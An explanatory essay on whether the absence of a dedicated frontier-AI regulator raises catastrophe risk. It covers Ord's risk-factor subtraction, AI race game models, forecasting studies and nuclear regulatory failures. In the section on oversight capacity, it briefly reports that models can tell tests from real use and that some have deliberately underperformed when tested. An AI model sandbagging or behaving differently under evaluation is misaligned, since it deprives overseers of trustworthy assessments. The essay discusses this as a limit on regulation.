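# Does the lack of an AI regulator raise the risk of catastrophe? The argument, its tests and the oversight bodies proposed

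## What it means to call a missing regulator a risk factor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. For most of the technology's history, each company has decided for itself how to test a new model, when to use it internally and when to release it to the public.

The operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence from a public regulator, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate for a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The US Congress has passed no law creating a comparable regulator for frontier models. Many researchers and some legislators think this gap makes a catastrophe more likely. Their opponents answer that many existing laws apply to AI, and that a new agency would add cost and delay without adding much safety. The dispute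 is hard to follow, partly because people use "no regulator" to mean several things, and partly because they often don't say what they are comparing when they call a catastrophe "more likely".

### The argument

Put in order, the case for worrying has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing fast.
2. Developers compete with one another, and under competition they invest less in safety than the public interest requires.
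3. Only a public body can find out about dangerous work inside a company and order the company to stop.
4. No public body has the means to do this.
5. So a catastrophe is more likely than it would be if a public body had those means.

Few people now dispute that AI is advancing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the best systems as improving significantly from month to month. The report is the closest thing the field has to an official survey. More than a hundred experts contributed, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It makes no policy recommendations, so neither side can cite it as endorsing its position.

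The premise about competition is ordinary economics. When harm falls on people who neither make a product nor buy it, the maker has too little reason to pay for preventing the harm. Bengio and colleagues add that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and that governments may face the same choice when they see AI as a contest between countries. Researchers have used formal models of such races to study when this happens. But Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay in favour of building up government capacity, concede that developers have strong incentives to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations and bring regulation down on them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. However, Bengio and colleagues found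 little evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term, and they note that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The premise is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is unclear.

The premise about public bodies is too strong as stated. An outside auditor can examine a model if the developer agrees, an employee can warn the press, and a large customer can refuse to buy. But private parties cannot force a company to hand over documents, and they cannot forbid a release. The defensible version of the premise is that only public authority can bind developers that do not cooperate voluntarily, and that these developers are the ones to worry about.

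Even with that repair, the argument needs a further premise, that a body able to stop dangerous work would use that power well enough to lower the risk. A regulator might approve a dangerous model, or it might give developers a reason to relax their own checks. Advocates of regulation seldom state this premise, and much of their disagreement with critics is about it.

### Ord's definition

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the term "risk factor" its usual meaning in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. An existential catastrophe, for Ord, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term covers extinction and also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An asteroid could cause one directly. A war between great powers might not, but it could lead governments to build or use weapons that would. Ord therefore treats such a war as a risk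 factor and measures its contribution by a subtraction:

contribution = P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest achievable level)

The same subtraction works for non-existential disasters if both terms refer to the same kind of disaster over the same period.

Ord worked through the war example in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put the total existential risk over the coming century at one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if everyone could be certain that the great powers would not fight. On these figures, great-power war adds about one in sixty, or somewhat more than a percentage point, to the total risk. The estimate is one person's judgement, but the method is useful because it puts direct threats and indirect conditions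 on a single scale.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) broadens the definition of a risk factor to include anything that can reduce people's ability to respond to a catastrophe, as well as anything that can raise its probability. The added part suits a missing regulator better, because the absence of an agency can't create a dangerous model, only leave one unstopped. An effective regulator would be the opposite of a risk factor, a security factor, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *existential risk factor* defines as something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe.

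Under this definition, the contributions of different risk factors can overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. If governments ended the race between AI developers by other means, a regulator would have less underinvestment left to correct, so its absence would matter less. A factor's importance also depends on the size of the risk it affects. Ord put existential risk from AI at one in ten over the century. He multiplied a one-in-two chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity by a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of their future. If weak oversight accounted for a tenth of that risk, it would contribute one percentage point, not far below his figure for great-power war. For someone who thinks the risk from AI is a thousand times smaller, the contribution of weak oversight would also be a thousand times smaller.

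Ord also warned Wiblin and colleagues that the concept is dangerous, because people can use it to redescribe almost any good cause as reducing a risk factor, and so drift towards general improvements at the expense of specific, neglected work. "Better AI governance" is open to this criticism. The way to address it is to specify exactly what an oversight body would need and how it would use it.

### Five questions to put to an oversight body

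We call those needs oversight capacity, which has five parts: information, expertise, legal power, independence and speed. The risk factor is the shortage of oversight capacity. Its lowest achievable level is the shortage that remains once a government has built the best body it realistically can. For every case in the later sections, we ask the same five questions, one about each part.

Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how a model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Bengio and colleagues also report that leading companies use internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outsiders cannot simply build their own copy to study, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.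 To learn what developers know, a public body therefore depends on reporting duties, rights of inspection, or employees who can speak without losing their jobs.

Even the best achievable regulator would be limited by gaps in the science. Officials with complete access to a model would face the same limits as the company's own engineers, who cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Models can tell some tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested, so a test team that finds no harmful behaviour has not shown that there is none. Bengio and colleagues also say that some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity even to engage with the research.

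A regulator's legal powers can range from requiring a report to forbidding a company to train, use or release a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards, so a regulator needs powers that apply before release. Companies may also resist a regulator's legal powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example from 2021, when the Australian government proposed that platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for the news they carried. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. A government whose economy relies on a developer's models may find it hard to order them switched off.

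A regulator may lack independence from industry or from the government. The more familiar worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But ministers who regard AI as a source of national strength also have their own reasons to want a model approved without close scrutiny, and an official whom they can dismiss may not resist.

An oversight body has to reach correct findings while somebody can still act on them. It would be too slow if, for example, it needed six months to evaluate a model that the developer replaces after three.

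An example with invented numbers shows how the questions combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance over ten years that some developer builds a model that would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. Suppose also that the developer's own safeguards catch half of such models, and existing agencies and courts stop one in ten of the rest. The present risk is then 4.5%. Now suppose the best achievable oversight body is added, and that it has an 80% chance of passing each of the five questions, given that it has passed the ones before. It stops a dangerous model only if it passes all five, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The risk falls to 3.0%, so the lack of this body adds 1.5 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

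| Invented assumption | Risk without the body | Risk with the body | Contribution of its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.5 points |
| The body's staff judge correctly only one time in ten | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.2 points |
| Existing agencies and courts already stop half of what reaches them | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8 points |
| Developers relax once the body exists, and their own safeguards catch only one in five | 4.5% | 4.8% | −0.3 points |

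Nobody knows the true values, so the example is not evidence about the actual risk, but it does show where the disagreements lie. A regulator that is good at everything except judging models achieves almost nothing, so we can learn little from a new agency's powers until we know whether its staff can judge models. When existing law is stronger, the lack of a regulator adds less to the risk, but still adds something. If developers rely on the regulator and drop their own precautions, having a regulator can raise the risk, and then the lack of one is not a risk factor.

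### The pacing problem

"The pacing problem" is lawyers' and political scientists' term for the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI has this problem because major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. Their example is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Legislators chose training computation because it had tracked capability fairly well. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more computation when answering. That computation does not count towards a training threshold, so a capable model can stay below it.

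Slow evidence compounds the problem of slow lawmaking, because reliable knowledge of AI's harms comes later than the capabilities that cause them. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting may leave people exposed. They also point out that companies can move to countries with looser rules, and that a handful of models now underlies applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. International coordination would help with some of this, but it takes long negotiations and limits each country's freedom to experiment.

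One of the two main suggestions for handling the dilemma comes from Winter and Bullock, who want governments to build capacity before they write restrictive rules. They argue that a competent institution takes a long time to assemble, so a government that begins only when the danger is plain will probably finish too late. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, capacity for testing before deployment, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers very little. They reject strict precaution for now because they think it could push development into countries with less oversight and delay real benefits.

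In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) prefers that public institutions manage their own use of AI with triggers set in advance. If a given capability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension follows automatically. Officials revise the scheme every quarter or half-year. Institutions would thus complete the slowest step, deciding what to do, before an emergency. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework, and somebody would still have to notice that a trigger had been met.

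The pacing problem is often presented as a reason for regulation, and sometimes as a reason against it, but it does not fully support either conclusion. It is a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, because a legislature will not keep the detail current, and to delegate authority to a standing body with staff, which can at least revise a rule without a new act of the legislature. But a standing body has its own procedures, and whether those are quick enough depends on the body.

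### The rival view: existing agencies, courts and liability

The most serious reply to the whole argument is that AI is subject to oversight even without a dedicated agency. On this view, AI does harm when somebody uses it for something, and most uses already have a regulator. Officials who understand medicines, aircraft or banks are better placed to judge AI in those fields than a new agency that would have to learn all of them at once. Courts can also apply criminal, contract and tort law to AI companies. Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying it gives a company a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. These regulators and laws already exist, whereas a new agency would need years to hire staff and write its rules.

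The US government has adopted a version of this position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), released that March, advises that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the document is not binding and creates no legal duties, so it shows what the administration wanted without changing any agency's powers. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses the recommendation, arguing that American leadership in AI needs a light-touch federal policy. That argument concerns the drawbacks of regulation and does not settle whether existing regulators could stop a dangerous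 model.

The existing-agencies view is strong for everyday harms. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool does not need a frontier AI agency. The view is much weaker for catastrophes, because of timing and gaps between agencies. Under liability rules, a company pays after the harm, and it cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and the user. They are unsure whether current liability rules are adequate. Sector regulators deal with a model when it is used in their sector. A model that a developer uses only inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one, is not yet in any regulator's sector. If one general-purpose model serves twenty industries, each regulator sees only how its own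 industry uses it.

In *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations*, the law firm McGuireWoods makes the more practical objection that the framework does not explain how, if at all, existing agencies should coordinate enforcement. The firm adds that courts have had to apply legal doctrines such as privilege to questions they were not designed for, and cites a New York federal court that applied the old rules on lawyer–client confidentiality to AI without guidance from Congress. A defender of the existing system could cite the same case as a success, since the court did reach an answer. But courts can adapt old doctrine in this way when disputes arrive one at a time and the damage is already done and limited, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

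### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI lacks a regulator may mean that no agency exists, that the existing agency is weak, or that it is not independent. These claims need different evidence, and a government that fixes one of these problems may leave the others unsolved.

The claim that a country has no AI regulator can mostly be checked by reading its statutes. It is true if no law gives a public body the duty to oversee frontier models specifically. It would be false in substance, though, if an existing agency had used its general powers to examine a frontier developer and change what the developer did. Even where the claim is true, the lack of a regulator may not be dangerous. Evidence linking it to catastrophe would be an actual hazard that no existing agency dealt with because each had a reason to think it was another's responsibility.

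Signs that an oversight body is weak include a small budget, too few staff with the right training, and no access to models before companies start to use them. The best evidence is its record in past cases. If its staff found a serious flaw that the developer had missed or concealed, and the developer then delayed or altered the model, the body has some strength. If developers routinely proceed over its objections, or if it learns of new models from press releases, it has very little. Formal status is a poor guide. A testing centre such as the one in the US Commerce Department evaluates models but cannot itself block them, and may still be better informed than a licensing agency with few engineers. A small number of enforcement orders is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the regulator is timid or that companies are following the rules.

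Independence is the hardest of the three to establish. The public rules on appointment, dismissal and funding show who could apply pressure, but not whether anybody did. Agreement with industry does not prove capture either, since industry is sometimes right. Stronger evidence of capture is a case where a body's technical staff reached one conclusion and its leadership announced another after pressure from a company or a minister. The best evidence of independence is a decision that went against the interests of the body's funders and was not later reversed.

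## Models of an AI race with and without a regulator

Researchers have modelled competition between developers as simple games in which companies race towards a valuable AI system. The games specify what each company stands to gain and lose, which makes it easier to check the premise that competition makes developers careless. In these games, a regulator sometimes prevents a disaster, sometimes changes nothing, and sometimes leaves the players worse off.

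### The rules of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the game that much of the later work builds on. Two developers race to finish an AI system that takes W rounds of work. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE means taking precautions, which costs c, and the developer advances at speed 1. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and gives a higher speed, s, so a developer who always plays UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. The market is worth b in each round, and the developers split it in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they share if they tie.

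A developer who always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything, including the prize. Playing UNSAFE half the time halves that probability. The table gives the payoffs for a single round before any disaster, with figures in brackets for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Developer's move | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c (1.0) | b/(s + 1) − c (0.6) |
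| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) (2.4) | b/2 (2.0) |

UNSAFE pays more whatever the rival does, so only the risk of disaster gives a developer a selfish reason for care.

Han and colleagues predict behaviour using evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members copy more successful members and occasionally try another strategy at random. A strategy prevails if the population is more likely to switch to it than to abandon it.

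### Where the three zones come from

Suppose the prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize and wins it sooner, which multiplies its average winnings per round by s. It keeps them with probability 1 − p. The next table shows average winnings per round, in units of B/W.

| Developer's strategy | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
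|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

The developers as a group do better with safety if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, that is, if p is above 1 − 1/s.

In a large population, developers will actually choose the strategy that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Comparing the row totals shows that safety wins if 1/2 is more than 3(1 − p)s/2, which means that p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer beats a safe rival and ties with an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes, while a safe developer ties with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, for a total of half a prize.

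Han and colleagues call the region above the upper boundary the compliance zone. Disaster is so likely there that developers take care without outside pressure. In the innovation zone, below the lower boundary, developers cut corners and on average gain by it. In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but the population still moves towards UNSAFE.

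| Speed advantage of UNSAFE | Safety is better for the group if p is above | Developers choose safety unaided if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| s = 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Han and colleagues report the same two figures for s = 1.5. They do not work through s = 3, but their formulas give 1 − 1/3 and 1 − 1/9, as in the table. The dilemma zone is half as wide at the higher speed. In the model, faster development benefits the group, so the more time teams save by cutting corners, the greater the risk must be before safety is worthwhile for the group. More competitors widen the zone, because a larger field is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins. With five teams and s = 1.5, the upper boundary rises to 0.94.

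On these results, a race needs a regulator only in the dilemma zone, and the kind it needs depends on p. If everyone else is safe, a lone corner-cutter earns (1 − p)s, which falls below 1/2 once p passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s = 1.5. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, safe development would therefore sustain itself once all the developers had adopted it, and a regulator would mainly need to get them to adopt it together. When p is between 0.33 and 0.67, the regulator would have to keep enforcing safe development.

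In a very long race, income earned along the way matters more than the final prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, safety is then better for the group only when p is above 0.5. But developers who start safe and then copy their rival win out over unsafe ones from p = 0.25. Between those values, developers are more careful than their joint interest requires, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking.

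The models also include a chance that somebody discovers an unsafe move, in which case the developer loses that round's income. This deters corner-cutting in a long race. In a short race, this risk drops out of the formulas because one round's income is trivial next to the prize, so a regulator that could only impose fines on the scale of ordinary revenue would achieve nothing.

### Harm to people outside the race

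The values of p in the dilemma zone are very high. If p were actually 5%, the race would be in the innovation zone, and a regulator that slowed it would do harm. But "the group" in this calculation consists only of the developers, so the model leaves out harm to anyone else.

An appendix to the 2019 model lets a disaster destroy some of a safe rival's earnings as well, and the boundaries for a short race do not change. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one would lose the prize anyway and so has little left to lose. In the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend the focus on developers by arguing that many of the most severe risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users. That may be true, but a catastrophe that starts with a developer could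 still spread to other people.

Suppose that a developer's disaster also harms outsiders by h times what the developer would have won. Safety is then better for developers and outsiders together when p is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5, this lower boundary drops from 0.33 to about 0.03 when h = 9, and to about 0.003 when h = 99. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because developers do not bear the outsiders' losses, so nearly all values of p below 0.78 fall in the dilemma zone. Liability would not help, since a developer that meets disaster has nothing left to pay with.

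So the finding that regulation is often unnecessary depends heavily on leaving the public out of the model. That may be a fair simplification for small, contained failures, but for the catastrophes that worry advocates of regulation, it removes the main reason for having a regulator.

### Penalties, pledges and the threat to race

Later models add penalties that do affect the prize, because they slow the offender down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) first tests a rule under which an institution slows every unsafe developer. The rule reduced corner-cutting in the dilemma zone, but also in the innovation zone, where corner-cutting raised the average payoff. A milder penalty suppressed less innovation but also reduced corner-cutting less in the dilemma zone. The institution would have to know s and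 p in advance to penalise only where it helps, and for a new technology it usually does not.

Their alternative is a voluntary pledge, in which two developers may promise each other before the race to play SAFE. Only developers who promise and then cheat are penalised, so one who openly refuses can take risks without penalty. With s = 1.5, open refusers dominated at low p, where the model favours risk-taking, and safe developers dominated at higher p. The results were similar whether a rival or an institution imposed the penalty. But when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

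In the dilemma zone, developers don't benefit from refusing to pledge, because those who would have kept a pledge play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses, leaving the refuser no slow rival to exploit. But this deters refusal by threatening more unsafe development, and outsiders would bear part of the harm if anyone carried out the threat. Pledges also fail in the part of the range that becomes a dilemma zone when harm to outsiders is counted. At p = 5%, the developers' own risk is small, so they refuse to pledge, which the rules allow.

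The same threat supports restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The paper was written after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research time to catch up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. In the pattern studied, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless capabilities are already too far ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both race. Fear of such a race can keep both firms slow without a regulator.

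For this to work, each firm has to know roughly where the other stands. When firms keep their most capable systems in-house, a rival may find out too late that the pause is over. A public body could help by verifying each firm's position, even if it had no power to block a model. Differences between developers may also help. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that the conflict between private and group interest shrinks considerably when some developers have far more connections and influence than others.

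The pledge models assume that every violation is detected. Suppose instead that a regulator catches an unsafe winner with probability d and takes away the prize. Safety then wins out only if (1 − p)(1 − d) is below 1/(3s). With s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, the regulator has to catch at least 44% of unsafe winners. With p = 0.05 it has to catch 77%, because the developers' own fear of disaster deters them so little. The invented oversight body in the earlier example, which succeeded about a third of the time, would only lower the upper boundary of the dilemma zone from 0.78 to 0.67, leaving most of the zone in place.

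### Why would the regulator enforce anything?

In the models described so far, the regulator imposes penalties automatically. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a player with its own interests. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. The regulator receives funding only if users adopt AI. Enforcement costs money, and punishing an offender costs more.

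The table sets funding at 4 and the enforcement and punishment costs at 0.5 each, values like those they chose. The last column adds a government reward of 2 for catching an unsafe developer.

| Situation | Regulator does nothing | Regulator enforces | Regulator enforces, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users adopt, developer is safe | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Users adopt, developer is unsafe | 4 | 3 | 5 |
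| Users do not adopt | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without a reward, a regulator does better in every row by doing nothing. Harsher penalties for developers make no difference, since the regulator never applies them.

The reward changes this, but only while there are offenders to catch. If all users adopt AI, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues found that in some cases the system then cycles. Regulators enforce, developers become safe, enforcement stops being worthwhile, regulators relax, and developers become unsafe again. Such a cycle might be tolerable for ordinary product faults, but not if one lax period were enough to cause a catastrophe.

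The result was better when users adopted AI only if the regulator had a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding and earns nothing, while one that enforces earns 3.5, so the regulator enforces even when every developer is safe. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses money by policing safe developers, and the arrangement breaks down. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluating frontier models is already expensive, and recommend public investment in the capacity to do it.

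These findings apply most directly to private auditors, which have to earn their income. Officials on fixed salaries may enforce the law out of duty, or because a court or a minister makes them. Users can discipline a regulator only over harms that they notice and suffer themselves. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that a regulator will use its powers just because it has them, and paying it per offender caught is a poor solution. A steady reward for competent inspection would avoid the cycle, if the government could recognise competent inspection.

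### People and language models in the same games

Fewer studies have tested whether people behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played the race online in pairs. UNSAFE was 1.5 times as fast, and the payoffs for each round were those in the first table above. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize of 100, unless a setback wiped out everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, so there was one group of players in each of the three zones.

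The experimenters had predicted more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move mattered more. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds of that player choosing UNSAFE next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen UNSAFE. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns came from exploratory analysis and need to be replicated. The experiment also had no regulator and no victims outside the game. If the patterns are replicated, showing developers that their rivals are being careful might work better than raising the penalty for carelessness.

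In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) instead had language models play the game of users, developers and regulators. In each run, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles, with no communication between them, for one or ten rounds. Enforcement cost either 0.5 or 5. To the user, an unsafe product was worth either 20% as much as a safe one or slightly less than nothing.

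In the one-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o became more trusting and followed the rules more often. Mistral Large moved to an outcome in which users refused AI, developers cut corners and regulators did not enforce. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Because the results depended on which model was used, they are evidence of how the models behave and provide very little evidence about regulation.

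*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in race games with two to five players, after first checking whether they understood the game. Models could recite the rules well and still make mistakes about the state of play or expected payoffs. Rewording the same game could also change their moves. Such simulations may be useful for finding ideas to test on people, but they are not a sound basis for designing a regulator.

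### Do forecasters expect a regulator to lower the risk?

Placing a real race in one of the zones requires an estimate of p, and informed people disagree about AI risk by a factor of more than a hundred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study with 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These forecasts are not values of p, because they cover the whole world and already allow for the safeguards participants expect. But with estimates this far apart, a regulator could hardly tell which zone a race is in.

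AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that there is no clearly correct set of past events from which to estimate such a probability. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving automated evaluators read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. The evaluators would forecast specific dangers up to a year ahead, and a high forecast risk would trigger regulation. This would reduce the developers' information advantage, but there would still be no record of past catastrophes against which to check the forecasts.

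Ord's subtraction needs two forecasts, one with a regulator and one without. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, but the survey did not cover how such a restriction would change the risk of catastrophe. The institute's separate study of AI-enabled biological risk also compared levels of capability, and the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if language models reached certain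 capabilities.

The nearest thing to a forecast with and without a policy comes from a 2023 workshop that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered a typical question. They estimated a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves recursively, by rewriting the software around the language model, if there were no restrictions on how programs could call such models. The estimate fell to 67% with such restrictions and to 60% with export controls on models as well. The effect is large, but the estimates come from a handful of people and cover only two specific rules and one step towards danger. None of these studies estimates how a regulator would change the risk of catastrophe.

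Even a bigger survey could get the wrong answer if it only asked how likely a catastrophe is "if a regulator exists", because governments are more likely to act after a scare. The Metaculus participants thought US limits on training computation by 2025 were three times as likely if a moderate AI disaster came first (30% against 10%). Worlds with a regulator may therefore be more dangerous to begin with, and a regulator that saves lives could look as if it raised the risk. Forecasters would need to compare two worlds with the same technology and accident history, one where a bill to create a regulator narrowly passed and one where it narrowly failed.

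## What specialised regulators did for safety in nuclear power, aviation and workplaces

No one can compare the same AI race with and without a regulator, so advocates of regulation usually argue from other dangerous industries. Nuclear power and civil aviation have had specialised regulators for decades, and serious accidents in both are rare. This record is weak evidence by itself and may overstate what regulators achieved, because reactors, aircraft and working practices also improved for other reasons. Official accident inquiries give much more detail about what regulators did, but they are biased towards failures because governments set them up after something has gone wrong. We can therefore learn from them how regulators fail, but not how often they prevent accidents.

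### American nuclear power before and after 1974

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the civilian nuclear industry and licensed its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics argued that the commission was too lenient on safety because strict rules would slow the growth it was supposed to encourage. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

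On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. Much of the core melted.

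President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission reported in October 1979 that human error had turned a minor fault into a major accident, but it traced the errors to poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from experience. In 1977, the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues in writing, and some NRC staff knew of the incident, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

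The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of plants already running, and that it mistook compliance with detailed rules for safety. It also found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split. The commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

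The accident is an imperfect test of separation, because the NRC had inherited staff and habits from its predecessor, which had also approved the reactor's construction. It still shows that legal independence is not enough. The NRC had the legal power to act and people inside it had the relevant information, but that information never reached anyone who acted on it.

The regulators also deserve some credit. The Kemeny Commission expected the radiation released at Three Mile Island to have a negligible effect on people's physical health, largely because the plant had a strong containment building, which American licensing rules required. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment building.

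### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from outside electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactor cores overheated and suffered severe damage, and about 150,000 people had to leave the area.

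The Diet, Japan's parliament, created an investigating commission that was independent of the ministries and could demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had prepared no measures to reduce the risk, but gave no specific instructions. It left operators to reinforce their plants against earthquakes on their own initiative, and by 2011 TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three reactors.

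NISA also told operators that they did not need to consider a total loss of power, because the probability was small. It then asked them to write a report explaining why this was reasonable. The investigators obtained the evidence only by using their legal powers, after NISA had ignored several requests.

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare ways of cooling a reactor after a large explosion or fire. The National Diet of Japan's investigators thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. The separated American regulator required the measures and the Japanese one didn't, which is some evidence for separation. However, no American plant has faced a comparable flood, so we don't know how well the measures would have worked in one.

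NISA had information and legal power but lacked independence and expertise. The investigators thought the lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture, which is plausible because officials who cannot judge an operator's technical argument have little choice but to accept it. An AI regulator with few engineers would be in the same position, even if its statute guaranteed its independence.

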